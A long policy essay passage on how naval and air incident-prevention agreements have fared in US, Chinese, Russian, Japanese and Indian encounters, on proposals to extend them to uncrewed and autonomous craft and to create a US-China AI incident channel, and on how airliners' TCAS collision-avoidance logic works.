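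Calling the pass safe implies that there was no breach to explain, but a pass made in answer to a provocation was presumably meant to be somewhat dangerous. A government can believe both accounts, since "safe" may only mean that the Chinese captain was in control throughout. But an assurance of safety in that sense gives an American captain little idea of what to expect next time.

In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024), a retired American submarine officer, argues that Chinese officials try to discourage American operations near China by deliberately making them seem riskier. This is close to Schelling's account of shared risk as a bargaining tool. China makes much the same accusation against the United States, which it blamed for "deliberately provoking risk" in the strait, according to Reuters.

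A machine that always obeyed the COLREGs would make this failure worse if it were in the *Chung-Hoon*'s place. The rules require even a ship with the right of way to act once the other ship can no longer prevent a collision by itself, so the Chinese captain could count on the machine to yield every time. A human captain might be stubborn or slow to yield, and that risk weakly deters a rival. A Chinese destroyer whose software obeyed the COLREGs would not have made the pass, but a government that wanted the pass seems to have little reason to install that software or leave it switched on.

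### Craft outside the rules

Navies negotiated most of these agreements, but other fleets now cause much of the trouble. Anthony and colleagues find that governments' talks on naval risk have left out coastguards, maritime police and paramilitary vessels, some of which are heavily armed. Maritime militias are especially difficult to deal with because they use fishing boats, and a captain who finds one in the way cannot tell whether its crew is working for the state.

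States can also mix naval and coast guard fleets. Defense News' *China has ‘normalized’ naval presence near Japan since political spat of 2025* (2026) describes a very large Chinese flotilla in which coast guard vessels sailed alongside warships. CUES covers the warships in such a group but not the coast guard vessels.

Uncrewed aircraft are another gap in the agreements. On the morning of 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven American surveillance drone, over the Black Sea. Janes reports that they stayed with it for 30 to 40 minutes, repeatedly flying close in front of it and venting fuel onto it. According to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023), one of the fighters struck the drone's propeller at about 7:03, and the Americans had to bring the drone down in the sea. Only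 the Russian pilots were in danger, since the drone had no crew, and the commander of US air forces in Europe said the fighter had nearly crashed as well.

The Russian defence ministry gave a different account in a statement carried by TASS (2023). It said the drone was flying toward the Russian border with its transponders off and had entered airspace that Russia had declared restricted for its war in Ukraine. According to the ministry, the drone then manoeuvred abruptly, lost height and hit the water. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian Defence Minister decides to decorate pilots who shot down US drone* (2023) reports that the minister, Sergei Shoigu, decorated the pilots for preventing a violation of the zone. By contrast, a Soviet admiral at an INCSEA review in the 1980s had promised to punish his pilot.

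Shugart writes that the Russian pilots' actions would have violated INCSEA if the drone had carried a crew. But the pilots' medals suggest that a wider definition would not have stopped them, and CNAS took the same view. The gap in the definition probably mattered more afterward, when Washington could call the flying unprofessional but could not cite an article that Moscow had accepted.

The lack of a crew also limited the consequences of the loss. Shugart argues that people react less strongly to a lost drone than to dead airmen, so rivals can fight over an area without going to war, and may therefore do so more often. Events in the Black Sea fit both parts of this argument. The Americans released a video, and Shoigu spoke by telephone with the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

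The flights and warnings continued. In August 2023 a Russian fighter approached another Reaper, which turned away, according to the Russian statement in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s Defence Ministry intercepts US drone over Black Sea waters* (2023). ABC News' *Russia warns it can respond to US drone flights over Black Sea* reports that Moscow threatened in 2024 to respond to American drone flights.

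Literal obedience makes gaps like this worse. A fighter programmed with the text of INCSEA would have no rule against dumping fuel on a drone. A human pilot can extend a rule to a case its drafters did not foresee, although these two pilots did not. The drone could have followed every rule and still lost its propeller. Shugart finds a similar gap in the US-China memorandum, which warns commanders not to shine lights at a ship's bridge but does not mention blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link, the nearest equivalents for an uncrewed craft.

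### Calls that nobody answered

A direct line between governments is supposed to help when the rules have failed. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, report that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered in two crises. The first followed the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The second followed the 2001 collision of an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island, which killed the Chinese pilot and forced the damaged American plane to make an emergency landing on the island. The United States could not get through on the hotline while the plane's crew was in Chinese hands.

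The two defence ministries have a separate telephone link. It went unused in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in early 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Karson and Koh explain that China never formally suspended the link, but made it unusable in practice by cancelling several related military dialogues after the Pelosi visit. Even in normal times, the two sides need 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is too long to stop a fight between two destroyers.

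Part of the trouble is that the two governments want different things from a hotline. In Shugart's account, American officials think it is most useful when relations are at their worst, whereas Chinese officials treat it as a reward for less hostile behaviour. Beijing also had grievances. When Li refused to meet Austin in Singapore in June 2023, he had been under American sanctions since 2018 for buying Russian weapons, as Asialink's *All talk, no dialogue on Asian security* points out. In the first hours of a crisis, calls may also go unanswered because officials don't know what to say until the leadership has decided, though that would not explain months of silence.

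Software would always answer a call. It could confirm within seconds, at any hour, that a message had arrived, whereas in 1962 Washington did not know whether its notice had reached the Soviet submarines. But the caller mostly wants to know what the other government intends, and an automatic receipt contains nothing about that. A caller could even mistake the receipt for a sign that a person had read the message. Speed is also a problem, because two programs that meet a thousand times an hour would have 48,000 encounters in the 48 hours it takes to arrange one call on the defence link.

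### Radar near Okinawa

Several of these failures occurred together in December 2025. A month earlier, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had said that Japan's military could become involved if China acted against Taiwan. The Chinese aircraft carrier *Liaoning* then sailed between Okinawa and a smaller Japanese island to its east, and its aircraft made about 100 takeoffs and landings in two days. Japan sent up F-15 fighters to watch.

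On 6 December a J-15 fighter from the carrier twice pointed its radar at the F-15s. The Japan Ministry of Defense's *Radar Illumination of JASDF Aircraft by Chinese Military Aircraft* (2025) gives the times as 16:32 to 16:35 and 18:37 to 19:08. Fighters use radar both to search and to aim missiles, so the same act could be routine or the last step before firing. Japan protested that the illumination went beyond what safe flight required.

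China's navy replied that it had announced the exercise beforehand and that the Japanese jets had harassed its aircraft, according to Newsday (2025). On 9 December a Chinese outlet released what it said was a recording of the announcement. The next day the Japan Ministry of Defense (2025) confirmed that one of its ships had received and acknowledged a short message saying that flight training was about to begin. The message did not say where the aircraft would fly or how many there would be, and China had issued neither of the usual notices to pilots and shipping. China had therefore given notice, but it was not much use, as Japan argued.

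A fuller notice might not have kept the aircraft apart, because the ministry also said Japan would have sent its fighters up regardless. But the Japanese pilots would at least have known what to expect. The existing rules offer little help with the radar use itself, because the CUES advice on fire-control radar covers only naval ships and naval aircraft, and the F-15s belonged to Japan's air force.

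Two hours passed between the first and second uses of the radar, long enough for a telephone call. The two defence ministries have had a hotline since March 2023. Jiji Press' *Japan-China Hotline Seen Not Functioning after Radar Incident* (2025) quotes sources who said it did not appear to be working, and adds that the two sides had held only three of their supposedly annual meetings since 2018. Japan's government would not say whether anyone had used the line that day. According to Defence Blog's *Japan frustrated as China ignores crisis hotline calls*, officials could recall only one call on it, a courtesy call of about twenty minutes between ministers. They had not used it even in July 2024, when a Japanese destroyer entered Chinese waters by mistake. It is still unclear whether Tokyo called in December and got no answer, or didn't call.

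Software would easily have prevented the failure over the notice. If a message format requires the place, time and number of aircraft, a program cannot send the message without them, and the receiving program can reject one that arrives incomplete.

The J-15 illuminated the Japanese fighters with its radar for about 34 minutes in all, and their pilots tolerated it. An automated fighter programmed to treat a radar lock as the start of an attack would have responded in the first few seconds. Each minute without a missile makes an attack less likely, so the pilots' patience was sound reasoning as well as discipline. A program would account for this only if its designers had included elapsed time as evidence.

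The two air forces still operate in the same skies. Xinhua's *Chinese military says air patrols over East China Sea response to Japanese* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 a Chinese military spokesman described new patrols as a response to Japanese provocations.

### The India-China border

India and China have several agreements meant to keep their border calm, including limits on the forces each may keep there. In 1996 they agreed not to open fire within two kilometres of the line of actual control, the unmarked and disputed line between their armies. In June 2020 their soldiers fought at night in the Galwan Valley with clubs and stones. Twenty Indians and at least four Chinese died.

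Shugart uses these clashes to show that confidence-building measures cannot stop a state that has decided to escalate, but adds that the agreements may have limited the deaths. The way the men fought is good evidence for this. India's foreign minister said afterward that the Indian soldiers had carried firearms but followed the long-standing practice of not using them. Fear of a wider war could also have restrained them. The restraint weakened quickly, and by September each army was accusing the other of firing shots in the air, the first gunfire on that border in decades.

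The ban on opening fire is probably the easiest rule in these agreements to program, because it names an act and a distance and does not depend on a seaman's sense of what "well clear" means. A machine would obey it under provocation that soldiers find very hard to bear. But the machine would need to know where the line runs, and India and China would give it different maps. A literal ban on shooting also does not cover clubs, so a designer who wanted a machine to push people back could equip it with anything the text does not forbid.

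Machines could make the erosion of an agreement more dangerous. The soldiers at Galwan kept their habit of not shooting after most of the trust between their governments had gone. An army that lost faith in the agreement could remove the ban on shooting from every machine on the frontier with one software update, and the other side would see no difference until one of the machines fired.

### Disagreement over the cause

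The texts of the agreements explain only part of the breakdown, though some critics blame them. After the *Decatur* incident, ISEAS asked what use CUES was if navies ignored it in the tense situations it was written for, and stressed that the code is voluntary. Shugart lists vague drafting and selective compliance among the usual weaknesses of such agreements. The notice from the *Liaoning*'s group is a fair example of vagueness, since no rule binding both sides had settled what it must contain. But vagueness can't explain why Chinese ships only shadowed American ones before September 2018 and then nearly hit one, since 45 yards is clearly too close. The rules were the same, but relations had changed. Washington had just put tariffs on $250 billion of Chinese goods and sanctioned part of China's military.

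That fits better with the view that the rules were sound and one side wanted the risk. If so, more precise rules would not help much. The side asserting its rights can also be accused of wanting the risk. Although the US government denied spying during the 1988 passage, unnamed Pentagon officials told reporters that one purpose was to collect intelligence on Soviet defences. Aceves quotes an analyst who said of the 1986 operation that "what you want is to provoke a response".

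Li raised a more fundamental objection in Singapore, saying that foreign ships came to waters that China claims "for provocation" and not for innocent passage, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia* (2023). Rules for safe encounters assume that both parties are allowed to be there, so a government that wants foreign warships gone has good reason to dislike a code that makes their visits safe and routine. China's foreign ministry insists that it respects freedom of navigation. That is compatible with Li's objection, because a government can accept the freedom in general and deny that it covers a particular ship.

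Li also asked why all these incidents happen near China and not near other countries. The pattern is real, but it could arise either because the rules legitimise an unwelcome presence or because China chooses to run risks, which a state would do where it cares most. The Black Sea settlement of 1989 is better evidence. The bumping stopped once the American and Soviet governments had agreed on the law and the Americans had stopped coming, although the rules on manoeuvring had not changed. This supports Li's diagnosis, though the settlement also took a Soviet leadership that wanted better relations. The State Department believed that Moscow had negotiated seriously only after the 1988 passage, in which case the dangerous operation achieved its purpose.

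The settlement did not last in that part of the sea. In June 2021 Russian forces confronted the British destroyer *Defender* off Crimea, an episode that Lawfare compares to the 1988 bumping. By then Russia had annexed the peninsula, but Britain did not accept that the waters were Russian, and a shared reading of innocent passage could not resolve that dispute.

The United States and China have no settlement in the South China Sea that could break down. On 20 October 2026 the American warship *Charleston* passed near Xianbin Jiao, a disputed shoal in the Spratlys. Xinhua's *Chinese navy tracks U.S. warship near Nansha Qundao* (2026) reports that Chinese forces tracked the ship, and that a spokesman called its presence an illegal intrusion and told the United States to stop. The report mentions no close pass. If there was none, the Chinese crews did what INCSEA would have required, even though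 their government still denied that the *Charleston* had any right to be there.

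## Proposals to extend the agreements to uncrewed systems and AI incidents

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an incidents agreement for autonomous machines as one of several confidence-building measures for military AI. They worried about machines that work properly as well as machines that break down. A commander can tell a human captain to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and expect sensible choices when a rival ship appears. An autonomous vessel does what its software specifies, even if the situation has changed and the commander would no longer want it to.

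Horowitz and Scharre wrote that the most advanced AI of the time could not understand broad guidance. Language models now can, so that part of the argument is out of date. But a commander still can't foresee every situation a machine will meet, or be sure what it will do there. In their CNAS report, they describe leaders who use autonomous systems in a crisis as tying their own hands, because the leaders commit to certain actions in advance. If so, it would help for the other side to know some of those actions too.

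Lauren Kahn, another researcher on military technology, argued for such an agreement in 2023, again with INCSEA as the model. In the 2024 report for CNAS, Thomas Shugart proposed specific provisions for the United States and China. They cover uncrewed craft in the air and at sea, whether autonomous or remotely piloted, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Shugart thinks uncrewed craft are at least as likely to meet crewed ships or aircraft as other uncrewed craft, and that encounters with crewed ones may be more dangerous because people could die.

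Shugart does not propose banning autonomous weapons. Some weapons already in service, such as the Israeli Harpy, can select targets by themselves. In a war each side would try to cut the other's communications, so a drone that could do nothing without its operator would be of little use. Because autonomy depends mostly on software, an inspector could not tell from the outside whether a drone complied with a ban.

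### The provisions

The measures that Shugart recommends or raises as possibilities are these:

- Uncrewed craft would use standard signals, perhaps including lights or markings that show how autonomous they are.
- Each side would provide radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could reach its uncrewed craft.
- Neither side would blind the sensors that the other's craft use to navigate and avoid collisions, or their control and communication systems.
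- Uncrewed aircraft would fly in a way that minimises hazards to other aircraft.
- A craft that was out of control would have some way of showing it.
- Armed uncrewed craft would stay out of agreed areas.
- No uncrewed craft would carry nuclear weapons.

Most of these provisions adapt older rules. The ban on blinding and jamming extends the rules on searchlights and interference to machines, and the areas closed to armed craft resemble the special caution areas of the 1989 agreement. The radio provision is a bigger change than it appears because, unlike a warship, an uncrewed vessel has nobody on board to answer a call. The call might go to an operator on another continent who is looking after several craft at once, or to a program with a few standard replies. Shugart qualifies this provision with "as feasible".

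The United States would first declare, on its own, that it will follow rules for uncrewed craft. Nine allies and partners that take part in CUES, including Australia and South Korea, would then announce matching measures. Next, American and Chinese officials would negotiate a "minimalist" version through their existing maritime talks, and a fuller agreement would come last. Shugart reasons that the first state to define a problem tends to set the terms on which others discuss it. If enough respected navies treat a rule as best practice, a navy that refuses it starts to look like a rogue.

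If the United States starts alone, it risks repeating the problem its destroyers had with the Soviet submarine B-59, whose crew said they had never received the signal that Washington had announced. A declaration can restrain American drones without Chinese cooperation, but a new signal won't work until Chinese watch officers have learned it, and they may have orders to ignore it. Announcing the signals through CUES would help, since the Chinese navy already uses that code.

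### What a rival can check

The American and Chinese militaries do not trust each other, so Shugart argues that an agreement should focus on things each can see for itself. A ship's crew can observe an uncrewed craft's position, speed, lights and markings, and sometimes whether it is armed. They can also compare the position it broadcasts with their own radar and judge over many encounters whether it follows the agreed rules.

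Observers cannot see whether a person or a program is steering an uncrewed craft, or what it will do if somebody comes too close or fires on it. Even ownership may be unclear, because several countries may have bought the same model, and a contractor may be operating it for a navy, as Saildrone has done for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf. Small craft are also hard to count. Shugart worries that rules on such matters will create suspicion even when both sides obey them, because neither can prove that it has obeyed.

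Applied to the provisions, this division gives roughly the following results.

| Provision | What a rival can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Marking of autonomy** | Whether the craft shows the mark | Whether the mark is true |
| **Radio frequencies** | Whether anyone answers | Whether a person or a program answered |
| **No blinding or jamming** | That a sensor or link has failed | Sometimes the cause, or who was responsible |
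| **Safe flying** | Distance, speed and course | Whether a close pass was deliberate |
| **Loss-of-control signal** | Whether the craft sends it | Whether control is really lost |
| **Areas without armed craft** | Visible weapons on a craft found there | Internal weapons, and craft nobody has found |
| **No nuclear weapons** | Very little | Almost everything |

Marking craft as autonomous would be useful but easy to abuse. An officer who knew that a program was steering might give the craft more room and repeat a signal in a standard form. But a government that wanted its drones treated cautiously could mark them all as autonomous, and one that wanted them to seem under firm control could mark none. Observers could catch only obvious lies, such as when the operator of a craft marked as autonomous chats over the radio.

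The nuclear rule does even worse, but it is the only provision that Shugart would not let either side suspend. An expert interviewed for the CNAS report also noted that the rule may conflict with the US military's policy of not discussing whether particular ships or aircraft carry nuclear weapons. The case for including it must rest on the stakes. A conventionally armed drone that misreads an encounter may sink a ship, but the same mistake with a nuclear weapon could be far worse, as the B-59 incident showed.

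Verification is sensitive in Beijing for other reasons. Shugart reports that Chinese officials tend to see it as an advantage for the stronger side, and that some Chinese experts believe Washington used arms control inspections to pry open Soviet society. They also tend to think that trust has to come before verification, whereas Western negotiators hope verification will produce trust. Rules that a crew can check from its own bridge avoid some of this dispute, because neither side has to admit inspectors.

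### A signal for loss of control

Under the COLREGs, a vessel that cannot steer is "not under command." It shows two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day, and most other vessels must keep out of its way. American air traffic rules reserve transponder code 7400 for an uncrewed aircraft that has lost the link to its operator. A military signal could be based on either.

Loss of control can mean several things, however, and a single signal would not distinguish between them. If the rudder jams, the machine can detect the fault and report it, as a human crew would. If the radio link fails, the machine can detect that too, and may still steer by itself. If the software has misjudged the situation, the machine will detect nothing wrong and won't send the signal. Only its owner can notice that it is behaving oddly, and by then it may have stopped responding to commands. Someone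 would then have to warn the other side by another route.

Attackers also have a reason to fake the signal, because it gives them an excuse. Even a little faking would make the signal unreliable, as the earlier example of the patrol vessel watching for hostile craft shows. In that example, 55 of 1,000 craft approached in a worrying way without announcing their course, and 36 of those 55 were hostile. Suppose 6 of the 19 harmless ones were silent because they were out of control, and that they now show the signal. The vessel should hold back only if the probability that a signalling craft is hostile is below one in six. With 6 genuine signals, that allows about 1.2 fakes, so the vessel should stop trusting the signal once more than about one in thirty of the 36 hostile craft use it.

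The ordinary course signal could remain useful even if about 86% of attackers faked it, because nearly every harmless craft can announce its course. A signal that a craft is out of control is easier to undermine. Very few harmless craft are ever out of control, so a handful of false signals can outnumber the real ones.

This makes the signal poor evidence of innocence, but it can still prevent collisions. A captain who sees the two red lights learns that the other craft will probably not give way, and should move out of its way whatever the other craft's intentions are. The signal would also be harder to abuse if it came with a required action. An aircraft that lost its link might have to climb away on a route published beforehand. A surface craft might have to stop its engines, which would deprive an attacker of most of the benefit of a false signal.

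Honest owners might also dislike the signal, because showing that nobody controls a drone shows that it would be easy to pick up. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone near the Philippines while the ship that had launched it was nearby, and returned it five days later. An agreement would probably need a rule on returning lost machines, similar to the 1989 agreement's requirement that hosts help stray soldiers go home with their equipment.

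### The half-rung

Shugart tested the proposed measures in a tabletop exercise, in which participants talked through the decisions they would make as a hypothetical crisis unfolded. Shugart found that one or both sides might set the measures aside once the crisis became serious, because uncrewed craft are useful for actions that fall short of killing anyone.

Strategists often describe a growing conflict as a ladder, in which each rung is more violent than the one below. Destroying a drone falls in the large gap between harassing a crewed aircraft and shooting it down, and Shugart calls it a "half-rung". A government under pressure to respond can destroy a drone and wait to see what the other side does.

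One exercise is weak evidence, since the players risk nothing and might choose differently with real stakes. But governments have behaved this way. In June 2019 Iranian forces shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If the aircraft had carried a crew, the strike would probably have gone ahead.

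Rules that protect drones from jamming and blinding conflict with the proposals' purpose because they take away one of the mildest actions open to a government in a crisis. CNAS (2024) therefore acknowledges that the measures may not work in a full-blown crisis, when uncrewed craft could themselves help keep things stable. Shugart would let either side suspend every rule except the nuclear one for uncrewed craft, for as long as it thought necessary. The rules would still have reduced the chance of a crisis starting.

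Suspending a rule openly is better than breaking it, because the other side knows to stop relying on it. But the announcement could also frighten people. If Beijing suspended the ban on blinding sensors one evening, American commanders would worry about what it planned to do that night.

The half-rung also depends on both sides regarding the lost machine as unimportant. Shugart argues in the same CNAS report that in the missile age the fleet that attacks effectively first tends to win, and that Chinese doctrine favours sudden attack to seize control of the air and of information. A fleet that relies on drones to see over the horizon might take the loss of three in ten minutes as the start of such an attack. A government choosing this step would need to tell the other side what it was doing, which is harder after it has suspended the rules on communication along with the rest.

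INCSEA did better than this in the crises of 1973 and 1983, but those ships had crews, and both navies knew that a mistake would kill people. The exercise suggests that machines weaken that restraint, so the earlier record may overstate how well a similar agreement would work for uncrewed systems.

### Provocation and other objections

A rival may also approach a machine on purpose to find out how it has been programmed. Shugart calls what the rival learns "stimulative intelligence". It is likely to be more useful when it reveals an autonomous drone's software than when it reveals how a remotely piloted drone's operators have been trained, because the same software may run on every craft of that type and does not have moods that change from day to day.

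The objection is a problem for Shugart because everyday behaviour is one of the things rivals should check. An American ship that approaches a Chinese drone to see whether the drone follows the rules acts almost exactly as it would to collect intelligence.

Part of the answer is to separate the rules a machine follows in ordinary encounters from those that determine when it fires. If both sides have published the distance at which their vessels turn away, a rival that tests it learns nothing new. The firing rules can stay hidden from such tests if the machine is not authorized to use force in peacetime, or if a person has to switch on that part of the software. A rival could still learn other useful things, such as the range at which the sensors detect a small boat, but it can do that without an agreement. Under an agreement, a reckless probe would at least be a recorded violation that the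 machine's owner could raise at the next review.

Shugart warns that in a crisis one side could treat a breach as grounds for escalating, so an agreement might leave both sides worse off than having none. Machines could make this more likely by committing many small breaches and recording each one precisely. A human lookout who judges that a ship passed "a bit close" may let it go, but that is harder to do when a log records 480 metres and the rule requires 500. Negotiators could address this by stating tolerances and by treating a single breach differently from a pattern.

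If the negotiations fail, they can also do harm by reducing already scarce trust. This is the main argument for amending existing texts, as Shugart prefers. CUES already mentions uncrewed aircraft, and civil regulators are revising the collision regulations for autonomous ships, so officers from both countries would be discussing familiar documents.

### The channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese leaders have lately given more attention to a different arrangement, a line for warning each other when something goes wrong with AI. Talks between their officials started poorly. At a May 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch.

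The idea came back in 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, just before President Xi's state visit. The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, because including them might have caused it to fail. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

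The next day both governments issued statements. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has one sentence on the incident channel, stating that the two sides agree to establish it. The list also includes an AI dialogue, with an exchange due in November, and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta. It ends by promising that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability between the two countries less dependent on their leaders.

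The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 11 November 2026) described a plan for officials in Shenzhen to share methods of testing AI and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) noted that it was not public who would staff the channel or what steps would follow an alert.

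Negotiations on the military memorandum proceeded separately. A working group on crisis communication and prevention held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). In mid-November, sources told the South China Morning Post that disagreements within the US administration were slowing work on the text, according to the Russian magazine *Profil*. The negotiators had hoped to agree on it before the Shenzhen summit.

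Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent afterward announced an agreement that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". It is unclear whether the incident channel has opened. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military understanding will work.

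Whether the understanding affects encounters at all depends on the choice between "any" and "major". An uncrewed patrol boat makes decisions all day about when to turn, whether to follow another vessel and how close to go. If a person must take part in every one, the boat is in effect remotely controlled. If the rule applies only to launching a major operation, as Bessent also put it, a program may handle the whole encounter up to the point of a serious attack. Most of the incidents in the naval record, including the 1988 bumping and the *Decatur*'s near miss, would fall below that level.

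The understanding also depends on working communications, because a person can take part in a distant machine's decision only while the link holds. A rival that jams the link removes the human from the decision. Shugart's provision against interference would therefore support the leaders' promise, although Shugart expects both sides to attack each other's communications as soon as a war begins.

### A design for the channel

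The governments have published so little about how such a channel could work that the fullest account comes from Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They outlined a design after Trump's visit to Beijing earlier in 2026. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and so endangers life or property in a way that needs an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes a gradual decline in a model's performance.

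Their examples include an autonomous system that malfunctions, thieves who steal a powerful model and spread it across the world's networks, and a compromised AI that attacks power or water systems in several countries. In each case, officials in one capital would need to reach people in the other who understand the technology. The existing hotlines connect leaders and generals, who may know nothing about model weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained AI).

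A three-tier framework would govern when the two sides use the channel and how it works in each case. It draws on the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that distinguishes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. These differ in urgency, since engineers can exchange notes on a new kind of failure over weeks, but a warning that a system is attacking hospitals has to arrive within minutes. Karson and Koh use "notification" instead of "reporting" because their system is voluntary and a report sounds like something a regulator can demand.

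The proposals would put civilians in charge. In the United States, the State Department could lead, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests new models from the main American laboratories. The State Department already runs the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notifications about nuclear forces. In China, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator. Military channels may be especially likely to go silent when relations worsen, as the telephone link between the two defence ministries did in 2022 and 2023. Routine messages between emergencies would keep the staff in practice and make silence easier to notice.

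Karson and Koh expect American officials to worry that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part. They answer that neither side can demand concessions for something both need, and they see signs that both now recognize the need. Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control" as a danger, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In Washington, concern grew after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model. The argument is plausible, but both governments would have to stay about equally worried about AI for years, and one that felt safer than its rival could start bargaining again.

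The channel is deliberately limited to technical facts. The two sides would not use it to argue about who was responsible, and they would handle clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere. These limits protect the channel from politics but make it harder to use in ambiguous cases. A Chinese utility that finds an unfamiliar AI agent in its network does not yet know whether the cause is a criminal, a malfunction or the US government, so its officials cannot tell whether to use the channel.

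The side that owns the agent may know whether anyone ordered the intrusion. If an American laboratory lost control of the agent, Washington could send a message saying that the agent is American and that nobody ordered the intrusion, and explaining how to stop it. The message would serve the same purpose as the two red lights a ship shows when it is not under command, but unlike the lights, it would work even if the agent had not detected a fault. As with the lights, the recipient would need some reason to believe it. Instructions that actually shut the agent down would be good evidence, because an attacker who supplied them would let the recipient end the attack.

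It is less certain that a government would send such a message, since doing so would admit a failure to a rival and perhaps expose a company to lawsuits. The government might also not learn of the failure in time. Karson and Koh acknowledge that neither country has a well-developed system for companies to report AI incidents to their own government, but they would start building the channel anyway because setting it up will take a while.

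### Encounters that last seconds

Two drones five nautical miles apart, each flying toward the other at 150 knots, meet in one minute. In that time an operator might notice the problem and start to type, but an official in Washington could not learn of it, find out what the American drone was doing, write to Beijing and get an answer to the Chinese operator. Even a channel with expert staff at both ends would need many minutes. Two software agents could finish their encounter before anyone knew it had begun.

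The drones' behavior in that minute depends on software loaded before takeoff. It would have to include signals, safe distances and a rule for what to do when no answer comes, which is why Shugart's provisions and the incident channel cannot replace each other. The provisions could also make the channel more useful by giving people time. If both drones turn away when they cannot interpret each other, their owners can discuss the matter an hour later with both aircraft intact. Turning away suits a patrol over open water much better than it suits a machine guarding a ship or a power station, which has nowhere to retreat to and whose caution an attacker could exploit.

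The channel matters more for the second encounter than for the first because a software fault, unlike one captain's misreading of a signal, may be present in every drone of the same type. If one drone mistakes a weather balloon for a missile, the others will probably do the same. A prompt warning would let the owner ground them and let the other side keep its balloons away until engineers had found the fault. But when only one drone is lost, there may be no obvious way to send such a warning. The event is too small to meet Karson and Koh's definition of an incident, and because it involves armed forces, it would more naturally fall under the military memorandum that the two governments promised in September.

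## Encounter rules that machines already execute

When two airliners fly toward each other, equipment on board can coordinate which one climbs and which one descends without the pilots talking to each other. This equipment entered regular airline service in 1990, and at least 25,000 aircraft now carry it. Ships have nothing comparable in general use, although engineers have been trying for years to write the collision regulations (COLREGs) into software. Like the two drones that meet within a minute, these machines have to act on rules loaded beforehand.

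### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Most large aircraft carry TCAS, a version of what regulators call an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). It works independently of air traffic controllers and acts when other safeguards have failed. In 1956 a scientist at the Bendix company proposed that such a system measure the time left before two aircraft meet rather than the distance between them. A month later two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), early designs failed partly because the two aircraft had to make compatible manoeuvres, which requires a dependable radio link. Congress made TCAS compulsory only after another collision, over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

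The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, explains how the system works. About once a second, an aircraft's transponder (the radio that answers air traffic radar) broadcasts a 24-bit number that identifies the aircraft. A TCAS unit that receives this number interrogates that aircraft's transponder. The reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, and the time it takes to arrive gives the distance. Repeated replies show how fast the two aircraft are closing.

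TCAS then divides the distance by the closing speed. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close at a quarter of a nautical mile per second. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS orders a manoeuvre when about 35 seconds remain, when these jets are roughly nine nautical miles apart.

Simple division fails when two aircraft drift together slowly, because they can be very close and still appear to have minutes left. TCAS therefore uses a modified formula, in which r is the distance and D is a safety distance of 1.1 miles at high altitude:

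time = (r − D²/r) / closing speed

If two aircraft are 1.28 miles apart and closing at 36 knots, dividing distance by closing speed gives 128 seconds, but the modified formula gives about 33, so the other aircraft counts as close enough for an alert. TCAS also checks that the aircraft are near each other in altitude, or soon will be.

To choose a direction, the computer predicts how much vertical room its aircraft would have if it climbed and if it descended, allowing the pilot five seconds to react. It normally picks the direction that gives more room, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can. It then selects the mildest order that provides enough clearance (300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude). In European radar data from the late 2010s, 64% of first orders only required the pilot to level off.

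Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly before the other. If it chooses to climb, it sends a message meaning "do not pass above", and the other aircraft must then choose a downward order. The aircraft repeat their messages at least once a second until the danger has passed. EUROCONTROL considers the usual term, coordination, a little misleading, because the aircraft announce their intentions rather than negotiate.

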